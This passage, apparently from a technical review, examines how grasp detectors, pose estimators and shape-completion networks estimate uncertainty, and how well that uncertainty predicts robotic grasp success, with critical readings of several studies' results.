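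They then compared the uncertainty of each predicted grasp with the quality that the GraspNet-1Billion software computed for it. Grasps with low epistemic uncertainty tended to be better on familiar, similar and new objects. Discarding grasps above an uncertainty threshold generally raised the mean quality of those that remained. The gain was small on familiar objects and largest on new ones, where a warning is most useful.

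The size of this benefit is hard to judge. Stephan and colleagues show it as curves, without a correlation coefficient or a failure rate. They also could not use the benchmark's usual score, because too few grasps remained after the software removed near-duplicates. They averaged over all predicted grasps instead, so an easy object with hundreds of overlapping grasps could count far more than a hard one with a few. The filter always left at least one grasp per image, so the experiment tested how well uncertainty can be used to choose among grasps, but not to refuse a scene altogether. The evaluation was entirely analytic, with no trials on a physical robot.

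Counterintuitively, high aleatoric uncertainty also went with better grasps on familiar and similar objects. Stephan and colleagues attribute this to contradictory labels. Their filter had removed colliding grasps, which left some objects with excellent labelled grasps in one set of images and none in another. Suppose a spot on a mug's rim has a quality label of 1 in half of the images and 0 in the rest. The variance of its label is 0.25, and a network that learns to predict noise will predict a high value there. A spot where no grasp ever works is always labelled 0, so its variance is zero. High predicted noise therefore marks places where a good grasp at least sometimes exists.

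Adding the two kinds of uncertainty together and refusing grasps with a high total could discard the best grasps. In the plots, the average aleatoric values are near 5 and the epistemic ones near 0.35, so a plain sum would probably follow the aleatoric part. On new objects, the link between aleatoric uncertainty and quality disappeared, which would make the total even harder to interpret. The direction of the link also depends on the labels. In the warehouse data that Son and colleagues used, where each label recorded one real attempt, a higher predicted variance went with more wrong predictions. Before setting a threshold, an engineer should keep the two parts separate and use grasps with known outcomes to check whether a high value of each goes with failure.

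Stephan and colleagues describe their work as the first to estimate the uncertainty of detected grasps directly. *Robot Learning of Shifting Objects for Grasping in Cluttered Environments* (2019) had already used dropout in robotic grasping, but to decide which actions a robot should try while it was learning. One strategy chose actions whose predicted value varied most between dropout runs, and another chose those with a predicted success probability closest to 0.5. These correspond to the two rows of the ensemble example. A robot seeks out such grasps in training because it learns most from them, but it should avoid them when working next to glass.

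Other researchers measure disagreement about the object instead of the grasp. *Measuring Uncertainty in Shape Completion to Improve Grasp Quality* (2025) applies dropout to the predicted hidden surface, and *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* (2025) uses differences between pose estimates to predict whether a grasp will succeed.

### Measuring familiarity in a single run

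The detector in *vMF-Contact* estimates both kinds of uncertainty without repeated runs. For each of 2,000 points on the visible surfaces, it predicts a grasp in which one finger touches that point. The network describes the closing direction, from this finger to the opposite one, with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve for directions in space. The distribution has a mean direction μ and a concentration κ. Its spread, which is wider when κ is lower, represents the aleatoric uncertainty in the closing direction.

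For the epistemic part, a second component of the network estimates how common the point's features were in the training data, and converts this into an amount of evidence m. The system combines the predicted direction with a default direction μ₀, which points straight into the surface:

$$\mu_0'=\frac{\kappa_0\mu_0+m\,\mu}{\kappa_0+m},\qquad \kappa_0'=\kappa_0+m$$

The default direction has a fixed weight κ₀ of 1. Suppose the network predicts a closing direction 40 degrees from the default. If the evidence is 9, the combined direction is 36 degrees from the default, close to the prediction. If the evidence is only 0.25, the combined direction is 8 degrees from the default. On an unfamiliar shape, where evidence is low, the gripper therefore closes almost perpendicular to the surface. This is a sensible fallback because the perpendicular is in the middle of the friction cone.

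Shi and colleagues trained the detector on 1,600 simulated scenes with only 12 different objects. To test the uncertainty estimates, they removed predictions step by step, starting with the least certain, and measured how the error changed. They compared the resulting curve with the one for the best possible order, which removes the worst predictions first. A gap of zero between the curves would be perfect. With the network design they later used on the robot, the gap was 1.93 for aleatoric uncertainty and 12.24 for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty had the larger gap with all six designs they tried.

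The epistemic estimate may still be useful, because it is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs, and ranking errors on simulated test scenes measures that only indirectly. Shi and colleagues did not report the more direct test of whether the evidence decreases for unfamiliar objects.

They did include unfamiliar objects in trials on a real arm, among them a soft cube, a glove and a cordless screwdriver. The trials compared a basic detector, a version that also learned to reconstruct hidden surfaces during training, and the same version with grasps sorted by uncertainty instead of by success score:

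| Version | Success, familiar objects | Success, unfamiliar objects | Cleared, familiar | Cleared, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic detector | 39.2% | 45.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| With reconstruction | 60.6% | 56.1% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| With reconstruction, sorted by uncertainty | 72.7% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

Sorting by uncertainty raised the success rate by 12.1 percentage points on familiar objects and 8.9 on unfamiliar ones. Sorting alone improved clearing by about 10%. The 39% improvement in the abstract compares the last row with the first, so it also includes the benefit of reconstruction.

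Even that gain may be due to chance. There were 18 experiments, and every clearing rate is a multiple of one eighteenth, which suggests 18 objects per entry. If so, sorting by uncertainty cleared only one more familiar object and two more unfamiliar ones. Each success rate is based on roughly two dozen attempts, so a difference of 12 points could easily be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues sorted the grasps by κ₀′, which they call total uncertainty. Because κ₀ is fixed at 1, sorting by κ₀′ gives the same order as sorting by the evidence m, so the aleatoric part had no effect. The robot picked at random among the ten best grasps and always made an attempt. Like the dropout experiment, the trials provide some evidence that uncertainty helps a robot choose a grasp, but no evidence that it helps a robot decide when to refuse one.

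*An Autonomous Adaptive Learning System for Robotic Grasping in the Circular Factory* (Shi, Wolf and Rayyes, 2026) later proposed using the uncertainty estimate to decide when a robot should look again. The robot would move its camera if uncertainty is high because its view is limited. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no measurements of it. The paper also classifies limited visibility as aleatoric in one passage and epistemic in another. For controlling a robot, whether another view would reduce the uncertainty matters more than which type it is called.

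### When several good grasps look like disagreement

A robot can grasp an upright can from any side. If ten runs of a network propose ten different grasp directions, all ten may be right. A robot that treated this disagreement as a warning would refuse to pick up one of the easiest objects in the bin.

*A Planar-Symmetric SO(3) Representation for Learning Grasp Detection* (2024) shows the effect with a long, thin box next to a flat cylinder 70 millimetres across. Only one rotation of the gripper works on the box, because at any other the fingers would hit it, and the network's rotation uncertainty there is small. At the centre of the cylinder, every rotation works and the uncertainty is close to its maximum. Near the cylinder's edge, the uncertainty is intermediate, and the predicted poses may be inaccurate enough to fail. The paper suggests rejecting those poses with a threshold, but a simple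 upper limit on uncertainty that rejected them would also reject the good grasps at the centre.

*MS-MEM* reports the same pattern for objects on a crowded shelf. Uncertainty about orientation is higher where several collision-free approaches exist and lower where neighbouring objects leave only one. This is the opposite of what is needed to prevent damage. A narrow gap between a mug and a glass bottle permits only one approach, so orientation uncertainty would be low where a small error breaks something.

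Averaging several good grasps can also produce a bad one. Suppose half the runs propose gripping a square box at 0 degrees and the other half at 90 degrees. Both would work, but the average, 45 degrees, puts the fingers on the corners. Shi and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity where two objects nearly touch, because a point at the boundary can belong to a grasp on either object.

One answer is to give each group of good grasps, known as a mode, its own place in the model. Liu, Qualmann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient End-to-End Detection of 6-DoF Grasps for Robotic Bin Picking*, do this for the approach direction. Their network takes a depth image of a bin, finds likely contact points and predicts one closing direction for each, with a spread around it. It then considers 18 approach directions, spaced at equal angles around the closing direction, and gives each a collision score.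 The resulting distribution is

$$P(a)=\frac{1}{\sum_i\sigma_i}\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma_i\,\mathrm{PS}(a\mid a_i,\kappa)$$

where a_i is the i-th approach direction and σ_i its collision score, 1 for collision-free and 0 for a collision. PS is the Power-Spherical distribution, which resembles the von Mises-Fisher distribution but is easier to draw samples from. On the can, many of the 18 directions would have a score of 1, and the spread κ would describe only the imprecision around each of them.

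Training without a spread forces the network to aim at the average of all the correct closing directions near a contact point. With κ, it can mark points where the labels conflict as imprecise, and these then pull less on the rest of what it learns. In simulation, with 100 scenes per level of difficulty, the share of successful attempts was:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
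| One approach direction, without κ | 71.0% | 59.5% | 49.9% |
| One approach direction, with κ | 81.0% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Up to eight approach directions, with κ | 87.4% | 75.8% | 70.5% |

In the challenging scenes, with up to 35 objects and noisy depth images, learning the spread raised the share of objects removed from 43.8% to 72.3%, and trying more approach directions raised it to 83.0%. The best competing detector removed 32.6%. This is good evidence that modelling several orientations and their spread produces a better detector.

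Liu and colleagues used κ in training and never refused a grasp because of it, so their work is not evidence that κ can serve as an alarm. They also restricted κ to values between 25 and 100, a spread of roughly 8 to 16 degrees, so even a completely unfamiliar object could not produce a much wider spread. In their example image, uncertainty was low in uncluttered areas that were easy to approach, the reverse of the pattern in *MS-MEM*. This is probably because their model handles the choice of approach direction separately, so having many directions to choose from does not increase the spread. Two detectors that both report "orientation uncertainty" can therefore give opposite signals about the same mug.

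On a real arm, their detector succeeded in 90 of 116 attempts and removed 90% of the objects. Four of the failures were double grasps. When the gripper was about to hit the bin or another object, the researchers stopped the robot by hand and tried the next approach direction, so the 77% success rate does not show how often an unattended robot would have collided with something.

A more direct solution is to fix one grasp and check whether the runs agree that it will hold, rather than whether they propose the same grasp. On the can, ten networks may propose ten different directions and still all give a particular grasp a success probability of 0.95. The entropy calculation above works this way. *MS-MEM* makes a similar separation by using the Beta distribution for whether a point is graspable and two von Mises-Fisher distributions for the closing and approach directions. Uncertainty about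 graspability was high mainly at partly hidden points and where a collision was likely, so it is much better suited to triggering an alarm.

*MS-MEM* also combines this evidence across camera views. For each grasp, the system multiplies the old values of α and β by a constant factor below 1 and adds the new ones. If one view gives α = 5 and β = 2, the uncertainty is 0.29. A second view with the same values and a factor of 0.5 lowers it to 0.19, while the expected probability stays at 0.71. This is reasonable if the second view is independent. If both views have the same fault, for example because the depth camera can't detect a bottle from either side, the uncertainty still falls even though the second view adds no information.

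In tests, predicted precision was lower when errors in the predicted directions were larger, as it should be. On a real shelf, the full system's grasp success rate was 30% higher than that of a version that could not push objects aside. That gain came from combining pushing with grasping, so it does not measure the value of the uncertainty estimate.

The choice of question matters even more with diffusion-based detectors. GraspGen, the detector by Murali and colleagues, refines random starting poses, so each sample can end at a different grasp. A wide spread is intended and reflects how many ways there are to hold the object, so counting it as epistemic uncertainty would repeat the mistake with the can.

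GraspGen's second network, which scores and filters the samples, is a better place to look for disagreement. An engineer could train five copies of it and have each one score the same set of candidates, which would avoid repeating the step-by-step refinement. Murali and colleagues train the scoring network on grasps from the generator itself, so its training data includes the kinds of mistakes it must catch. However, if all five copies learned from the same simulated grasps, none would learn about anything the simulation leaves out.

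## What if the robot knows the object but not exactly where it lies?

If the robot has an exact model of the mug, it does not have to guess the shape of the hidden side. Most of its uncertainty is then about the mug's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A planner can treat the estimated pose as exact, or it can use a probability distribution over all the poses that fit the camera image, called a pose posterior. The grasp that does best across this distribution often differs from the one that looks best at the estimated pose.

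### Why the highest score can be a poor target

Suppose a detector predicts success probabilities of 0.2, 1.0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for six gripper positions spaced one centimetre apart along an object. A perfectly accurate arm should aim for the second position. If the arm reaches its target only half the time and otherwise lands one centimetre to the left or right, with equal probability, aiming for the second position succeeds 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 = 55% of the time. Aiming for the fifth succeeds 80% of the time, because the positions on either side also have a success probability of 0.8.

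Johns, Leutenegger and Davison (2016), in *Deep Learning a Grasp Function for Grasping under Gripper Pose Uncertainty*, built a system around this idea. From one depth image, their network predicts a score f for each of 8,712 gripper poses above a table. The software then replaces each score with an average over the poses the gripper might reach:

$$f_{\text{robust}}(q)=\sum_{q'}P(q'\mid q)\,f(q')$$

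Here q is the pose the robot aims for and q′ is the pose it reaches. Because this step comes after the network has run, an arm with a different error can use the same network. The method was designed for errors in the gripper's position, but the calculation is the same when the object's position is uncertain, because a successful grip depends on their relative position.

Johns and colleagues compared three targets: the object's centre, the pose with the highest score, and the pose with the highest averaged score. They tested these on 1,000 new objects in simulation and 20 everyday objects with a real arm.

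| Test | Object's centre | Highest score | Highest averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, position error of 5 mm | 76.7% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Simulation, position error of 20 mm | 63.8% | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Real arm, its own error | 75.2% | 78.0% | 80.3% |
| Real arm, error added on purpose | 64.8% | 62.4% | 70.1% |

Averaging helps a lot when the arm is imprecise but hardly matters when it is precise. With large errors, aiming for the highest score did even worse than aiming for the object's centre. The 14-point difference in simulation is too large to be due to chance, but the differences in the real tests could be, because those tests used five placements of each object, or about 100 attempts per method.

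The epsilon metric has the same weakness as a single high score, because it is calculated as if the fingers land exactly as planned. Weisz and Allen, in *Pose Error Robust Grasping from Contact Wrench Space Metrics*, tested it on 96 models of tools with five high-epsilon grasps each. They simulated each grasp at 18,081 combinations of shift and rotation, moving the object by up to a centimetre in two directions and turning it by up to 20 degrees, and counted how often the hand still achieved force closure. For 72 of the 96 tools, the grasp with the highest epsilon was not the one that most often kept force closure.

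Weisz and Allen then repeated the comparison with a real hand and ten objects, which they displaced at random. The grasps chosen for robustness lifted the object in 85 of 93 trials, compared with 63 of 93 for the grasps with the highest epsilon. Almost all the difference came from five large or complex objects (35 of 43 against 16 of 43). The other five were light and roughly cylindrical, so the hand could wrap around them and either grasp usually worked. The random displacements came from the same range of errors that they had used to rank the grasps, so the robot's planner had the right error model, which a real system would have to obtain.

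An object can also move before the grip is complete. If one finger touches the mug early, it may push the mug into the other finger or tip it over. In *Physically-based Grasp Quality Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2012), Kim, Iwamoto and colleagues simulated this motion as the hand closes, starting from many slightly different poses. Their follow-up, *Physically-based Grasp Quality Evaluation under Pose Uncertainty* (2013), found that including both the motion and the pose error significantly improved predictions of real success rates.

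### Accurate poses and failed grasps

Pose estimators have become so accurate that this might seem unnecessary. The usual accuracy test, called ADD, places the object's model at the true pose and at the estimated pose and measures the average distance between matching points:

$$\text{ADD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|(Rx_i+t)-(\hat{R}x_i+\hat{t})\bigr\|$$

The x_i are points on the model, R and t are the true rotation and position, and the symbols with hats are the estimates. For symmetric objects, a variant called ADD-S uses the nearest point instead of the matching one. An estimate passes if the average distance is less than a tenth of the object's diameter. For a mug 12 centimetres across, an estimate that is 11 millimetres off passes, but the finger in the earlier example had only 5 millimetres of clearance from the bottle.

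Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, measured how many grasps fail because of this tolerance. They used 15,800 real colour-and-depth images of 13 objects from LINEMOD, a standard dataset that records each object's true pose. For each image, a planner proposed 16 grasps and a physics simulator tested them on a scanned model of the object at its recorded pose. Friction, mass and centre of mass varied from image to image, and the planner did not know their values. A grasp succeeded if the object ended up at least 5 centimetres above its resting height.

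The pose estimates came from FoundationPose, a leading estimator that repeatedly adjusts the pose until a rendering of the model matches the image. On the 2,579 test images, 99.7% of its estimates passed the accuracy test. A planner that treated these estimates as exact chose a successful grasp in 79.1% of the images, compared with 85.6% when it received the recorded pose.

The planner failed in 209 of every 1,000 images. In about 123 of these, none of the 16 grasps would have worked. About 21 more failed even with the recorded pose, and pose error caused the remaining 65 or so.

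Sarowar and Kim added random errors to the recorded pose to see which errors matter. Rotation errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees left the pass rate at 100% but lowered grasp success from 85.6% to 80.9%. Position errors of 5 millimetres along each axis lowered the pass rate to 95.1% and grasp success to 75.9%. FoundationPose's median errors were 1.9 degrees and 4.4 millimetres.

The planner lost the most grasps per image when the pose estimate was off by 5 to 10% of the object's diameter. Its success rate on those images was 79.6%, compared with 98.4% when it used the recorded pose. But only 186 test images had errors in that range, and they account for about 35 of the roughly 168 grasps lost to pose error. Most of the losses came from smaller errors, which an accuracy test twice as strict would not have caught.

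Position errors were also the main cause of failed grasps in other simulations. In *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026) took grasps that work at the true pose and checked how many still worked at the estimated one, using 21 household objects and nine grippers. With FoundationPose, 89.9% still worked, compared with 59.4% for an older estimator, MegaPose. The share fell steadily as the position error grew but depended little on rotation error alone. Their simulator held each object in place until the fingers had closed, so a badly placed finger could not knock it over, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

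Pose estimates are much worse without a depth camera. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (Joyce, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested five estimators that use a single colour image and found that some grasps failed even when the pose estimate was more accurate than average by the standard measures.

### Building a pose posterior from past errors

FoundationPose returns a single pose with no indication of how wrong it might be. Sarowar and Kim left the estimator unchanged and used its past errors to create a pose posterior around each estimate:

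1. Run FoundationPose on 8,942 training images with known poses. For each image, store the residual, which is the rotation and shift that would turn the estimate into the true pose.
2. For a new image, compute ten features. They describe how well the model at the estimated pose fits the depth image and the object's outline, and from which side the camera sees the object.
3. Find the 64 training images of the same object with the most similar features, and randomly draw 16 of their residuals.
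4. Apply each residual to the new estimate to obtain 16 possible poses.
5. Simulate every candidate grasp at each of these poses, under four settings for friction, mass and centre of mass.

The score of a grasp a is its success rate over all of these simulated lifts:

$$\bar{s}(a)=\frac{1}{16\times 4}\sum_{m=1}^{16}\sum_{p=1}^{4}y(a;T_m,\theta_p)$$

where y is 1 if the grasp succeeds at pose T_m under physics setting θ_p and 0 if it fails. Each grasp goes through 64 simulated lifts, so an image with 16 grasps needs 1,024. Suppose a grip near the edge of the mug's handle works in all four settings at the estimated pose but in only 40 of the 64 lifts, while a grip on the body works in 60 of 64. The first has a perfect score if the pose is treated as exact, but the planner now prefers the second, by 0.94 to 0.63.

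The residuals also include any constant error. If FoundationPose tends to place the mug 3 millimetres too close to the camera, most residuals will shift it away from the camera. To preserve this kind of error, the method stores position residuals relative to the camera and rotation residuals relative to the object.

The planner that used the posterior chose a successful grasp in 85.9% of the test images, compared with 79.1% for the planner that didn't. They chose different grasps in 730 images. Only the first planner's grasp succeeded in 185 of these, and only the second's succeeded in nine. In the 186 images with errors of 5 to 10% of the diameter, the posterior raised the success rate to 98.4%, the same as with the recorded pose.

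The overall result is 0.3 points higher than that of the planner that knew the recorded pose (95% interval for the difference: −0.3 to +0.9 points). This comparison probably makes the posterior look better than it is. The planner with the recorded pose tried each grasp under only four physics settings, so many grasps must have tied for the best score, whereas the posterior's 64 lifts separate grasps more finely.

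Sarowar and Kim gave 64 lifts to the planner that trusted FoundationPose's estimate to check how much the extra lifts help. They also tried simpler pose distributions. The last two columns show how often the actual error fell within the range that should contain 90% of errors.

| Poses considered | Grasp success | Rotation errors within range | Position errors within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only, 4 lifts per grasp | 79.1% | – | – |
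| Estimate only, 64 lifts per grasp | 81.4% | – | – |
| Normal distribution with matching spread | 84.9% | 92% | 69% |
| Residuals from the other 12 objects | 85.4% | 85% | 81% |
| Any residuals from the same object | 85.7% | 86% | 85% |
| Residuals from similar images of the same object | 85.9% | 87% | 84% |

About a third of the improvement over the original planner came from the extra lifts. A plain normal distribution accounts for 3.5 of the remaining 4.5 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from considering pose error at all, rather than from the realistic shape of the residuals, which Sarowar and Kim emphasise.

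Choosing residuals from similar images hardly changed which grasps succeeded, but it made the posterior's spread a better predictor of the actual position error, raising the rank correlation between them from 0.38 to 0.65. On the quarter of images where each planner was most confident, the posterior planner succeeded 98.8% of the time and the original planner 90.2%. A conformal rule can use the same confidence score to decide which grasps to refuse. The posterior is still slightly overconfident, since 16% of position errors fell outside a range that should contain 90% of them.

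### Hidden objects and a second view

The researchers then applied the method, with the same stored residuals, to LM-O, a set of cluttered images in which objects partly hide one another. Across 1,474 views of eight objects, success rose from 68.3% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% when using the recorded pose. The posterior closed about two thirds of the gap. The stored residuals came from less obstructed views, which may explain the remaining gap. Adding obstructed images to the collection might help, but nobody has tested this.

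A second camera view improved grasp success only slightly. For the 22% of test images with the least confident choices, the software combined the posterior with one from another image taken about 29 degrees to the side. This raised overall success by 0.4 points, or about one more successful grasp for every 55 extra images. Using a second view for every test image raised success by 0.6 points, to 86.5%.

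Even this small gain depended on knowing exactly how the camera had moved, which the software calculated from the recorded object poses. A real robot would have to move its camera, measure the movement and risk touching something on the way.

Planning took 0.7 seconds of processor time per image with the estimate alone, 10.3 seconds with the posterior and 20.5 seconds with two views. The simulated lifts are independent, so they can run in parallel on many processor cores.

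### How far the simulated results carry over

All of these grasps took place in simulation, and the planner used the same simulator, object models and range of physical properties as the test. The comparison between planners is fair, but a real mug may behave differently from its simulated copy, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well a physical robot would perform.

The simulator also contained only the target and a table, so although the photographs show clutter, a grasp that would have broken a neighbouring bottle could still count as a success. To prevent such damage, the planner would have to include the neighbouring objects, and the uncertainty in their poses, in every simulated lift. Every method was given the object's exact visible outline, which a real robot would have to find.

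The 2,579 test images come from only about 52 blocks of 50 consecutive frames, so they are not fully independent. The reported intervals treat them as independent and are probably too narrow. LINEMOD also shows each static scene from a moving camera, so the stored residuals can come from the same arrangement and lighting as the test image, even though the method excludes nearby frames. This is less of a concern because the result was also good with residuals from other objects.

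### Comparing three pose estimators

*Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* describes a way to predict grasp failure without running a simulation at the time of the grasp. Three estimators process the same colour image. The principal one determines where the robot will grip, and the other two serve only as a comparison.

Each comparison gives six signed differences, three for position and three for rotation. A small neural network takes all twelve values as input and predicts whether a grasp based on the principal's estimate will succeed. Its inputs exclude the estimated pose itself because the training images cover too few poses for the network to learn from them.

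The training data came from 3,152 real views of 15 objects: seven groceries and household items from the YCB-V dataset, and the eight toys and tools in the LM-O dataset. For each view, a simulator placed the object at its true pose and carried out a hand-designed grasp at its estimated pose. The researchers tested a two-finger gripper and a tendon-driven hand whose fingers adapt to the object's shape, and kept a fifth of the trials for testing.

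They compared their network with a simpler rule that averages the ADD distances between the principal's estimate and the other two estimates, then predicts failure if the average exceeds a learned threshold. The first row below is a further comparison, calculated from the success rates they report for each object.

| Prediction method | Correct, two-finger gripper | Correct, adaptive hand |
|---|---|---|
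| Always predict the object's more common outcome | about 75% | about 80% |
| Threshold on the average distance | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Separate network for each object | 85.4% | 89.1% |
| One network for all objects | 88.8% | 91.3% |

The threshold was only about five points better than using the object's record alone and ignoring the image. The shared network gained another nine points with the two-finger gripper, so the direction of a disagreement seems to contain information that a single distance omits. For example, at least 80% of the position error was along the camera's line of sight, because a colour image gives little information about depth.

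These figures are somewhat too favourable because they come from the version of each network that did best on the test data. They also give only the share of correct predictions. To judge the risk of damage, one would need to know how many of the grasps predicted to succeed failed. If all three estimators make the same error, there is no warning, as with an ensemble.

### Does pose error follow a normal distribution?

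*Consensus-Driven Uncertainty* argues against the easy method of creating more training data by adding normally distributed noise to known poses, because the errors of real estimators are correlated. An estimator that gets the mug's rotation slightly wrong may also misplace it sideways, so that its outline still matches the image. Independent noise would rarely produce this combination, so a network trained on such noise would learn the wrong warning signs.

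Sarowar and Kim's comparison supports this argument, because the normal distribution had weak position coverage. *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025) seems to contradict it. Its errors were close to normal for almost every pose component, and its 95% ranges contained more than 90% of the errors. But the components can still depend on each other when each follows a normal distribution, and the paper did not test grasping.

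A single normal distribution is wrong when the image fits two separate poses, as when a hidden handle could point left or right. *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025) instead trains an estimator to produce many possible poses directly. The robot can use the spread of these poses to choose its next camera position, or look for grasps that would work for several of them.

### Predicting failure from the spread alone

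Ening, Mohammed and Utne (2025), in *Towards a framework for evaluation of spatial uncertainty for risk-based robotic decision-making*, tested whether the size of the uncertainty is enough to predict failure. Their intended use is underwater maintenance of oil and gas equipment, where a failed operation could cause a leak. The input is six standard deviations, one for each component of the object's pose. A naive Bayes classifier combines them:

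$$P(\text{success}\mid\sigma)\propto P(\text{success})\prod_{i=1}^{6}p(\sigma_i\mid\text{success})$$

The classifier learns how common each level of spread is among successful grasps and among failed ones, and treats the six values as independent once the outcome is known. This takes very little computation, and the classifier can keep learning after every attempt.

In 1,000 simulated operations, a robot arm had to pick up a brass pump part, move it 20 centimetres and turn it by 90 degrees. It succeeded 641 times. The classifier predicted 67% of the outcomes correctly, but always predicting success would have been right 64% of the time. If the robot had attempted only the operations predicted to succeed, 70% of its attempts would have succeeded. It would have avoided 127 of the 358 failures but also skipped 98 operations that succeeded.

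Part of the problem is that an estimate with a wide spread could be far off but may happen to be good, and even a perfect classifier could not tell which from the spread alone. The predicted probabilities of success were fairly accurate at the high end, where a typical prediction of 90% matched a success rate of 89%. They were too low at the other end, where a typical prediction of 9% went with a success rate of 37%.

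A small test with real camera data revealed a more serious weakness. Ening and colleagues took six scans of the pump part and had an estimator propose 50 poses for each. The classifier predicted that four of the six simulated operations would succeed, but all six failed. The proposed poses were close together but offset from the true one. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that poses can be close together and still be wrong. Stored residuals would reveal such an offset because they measure the distance from the true pose.

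### What each method needs

| Method | Knowledge of the object | Data to collect in advance | Needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | None | Simulated grasps on 1,000 other objects, and the arm's error | One depth image and one network run |
| Weisz and Allen | Exact model | Thousands of simulations per grasp, and an assumed error range | One pose estimate |
| Sarowar and Kim | Exact model | Images with known poses | One pose estimate and 1,024 simulated lifts |
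| *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* | Exact model and a hand-designed grasp | Images with known poses, and a simulated grasp for each | Three pose estimates and a small network |
| Ening and colleagues | Exact model | About 100 outcomes of the same task | One pose estimate with a reliable spread |

For a warehouse that often adds new products, images with known poses may be the largest cost. LINEMOD provided nearly 700 training images per object on average. The residuals from other objects worked almost as well, so a new mug might need only a 3D model. This substitution is safe only if the estimator makes similar errors on the new object, and it could easily make different ones on a transparent mug. The 3D model may not have to be perfect. When Burde and colleagues planned grasps on models reconstructed from photographs, they found fewer usable grasps,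 but when the pose was accurate, those grasps worked about as well.

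## What if part of the object is hidden?

If the robot has no model of the mug, it can use shape completion to fill in the side hidden from the camera. But several shapes may fit the same image, and a grasp that would hold one may miss or collide with another.

### How one guess misleads the planner

A completion network learns from examples that pair a partial view of an object with its full shape. *Robust Grasp Planning Over Uncertain Shape Completions* (Lundell, Verdoja and Kyrki, 2019) divides the space around an object into 40 × 40 × 40 voxels. Its network takes in the voxels where the camera saw a surface and gives every voxel a probability of being inside the object. Software usually keeps the voxels with a probability above 0.5 and turns them into a closed surface, on which a planner can place grasps.

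The training penalty is cross-entropy, as it is for success scores, so the ideal output for a point is the share of matching cases in which it lies inside the object. Suppose a mug's hidden handle takes up 15 degrees of the circumference and could be anywhere in a 90-degree arc at the back. A point in the middle of the arc is inside the handle in one case out of six, so its probability is 0.17. No point in the arc reaches 0.5, so the completed mug has no handle even though each prediction is correct. The planner may then send a finger into the real handle.

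The network may also be unable to predict the shape accurately. When Lundell and colleagues used an earlier network, which outputs a single shape, to complete a metal cup, it made the cup much too thin and left the handle detached from the body. Their own network, run repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout, produced a different cup each time. One was solid, one was too thin in its lower half, and one had an irregular surface. The cups differed only in the parts the camera had not seen. *ShapeGrasp* (2026) likewise names incorrect completed geometry as a reason grasp planning fails.

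Even so, using one completion is usually better than using none. Mansour and colleagues ran simulated tests in which about 87% of each strawberry was hidden. The same detector succeeded in 34% of its attempts when given only the visible points and 76% when given the completed shape. *Single-View Shape Completion for Robotic Grasping in Clutter* (2025) reports that completion also helped a real robot grasp household objects in clutter. *Grasp Learning* (2022), a review of the field, leaves open whether completing the shape before planning is the best way to use it. The detector in *vMF-Contact* instead learns to reconstruct hidden surfaces as part of its training.

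### Judging each grasp on many shapes

Lundell and colleagues kept all the versions of the object and looked for a grasp that works on most of them. The planner proposes candidates on the average shape, because planning separately on every version would take too long. It then scores each candidate g by its average epsilon metric over the N completed shapes o₁ to o_N:

$$\bar\varepsilon(g)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon(g;o_i)$$

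This is the same idea as averaging over a pose posterior, with possible shapes in place of possible poses.

The researchers tested each method with 100 grasps on a real arm with a three-fingered hand, using ten objects in five orientations and two camera positions. A grasp counted as a success if the object stayed still in the hand while the arm lifted it and turned the hand 90 degrees each way. The method with 20 completions succeeded 59% of the time, and the earlier single-shape network succeeded 48% of the time. The difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but the two methods also used different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of considering many shapes.

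The simulated comparison included the same network with dropout turned off, so that it produced one completion instead of ten. On new objects, the chosen grasps had an average epsilon of 0.065 with ten completions and 0.030 with one. On objects from the training set, the single completion did slightly better (0.076 against 0.068). The completed shapes were about equally accurate in both cases, so the gain on new objects must come from the choice of grasp. Considering many shapes therefore seems to help most when the object is unfamiliar.

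It was also slow. Completion took 87 seconds instead of 7, and planning and evaluating grasps took 83 seconds instead of 17. Much of this work could run in parallel.

### Ranking grasps by local spread

*Measuring Uncertainty in Shape Completion to Improve Grasp Quality* describes a faster method that leaves the grasp detector unchanged. It runs the completion network 60 times and measures the standard deviation σ of each predicted point, which ranged from 2 to 6 millimetres and was usually largest on the far side. The detector proposes 15 grasps on the average shape. Software then lowers each score S by the total spread of the points between the fingers:

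$$S'=S-w\sum_{p}\sigma_p$$

The weight w sets how much the spread counts. Points that the camera captured have no spread, so a grasp on the visible side gets no penalty. Because the formula adds the spread instead of averaging it, a grasp that encloses many uncertain points gets a larger penalty than one that encloses a few.

The researchers tested this with two detectors, GPD and PointNetGPD. They placed each of ten household objects ten times and carried out the five best-ranked grasps each time, or 500 grasps per entry:

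| Input to the detector | GPD | PointNetGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Visible points only | 35% | 18% |
| One completed shape | 51% | 32% |
| Average of 60 completions, re-ranked by spread | 58% | 49% |

The 17-point gain with PointNetGPD is too large to be due to chance. The 7-point gain with GPD is less certain, because five grasps on the same placement are not independent. On a mug, re-ranking raised GPD's success rate from 56% to 68% but left PointNetGPD's at 80%.

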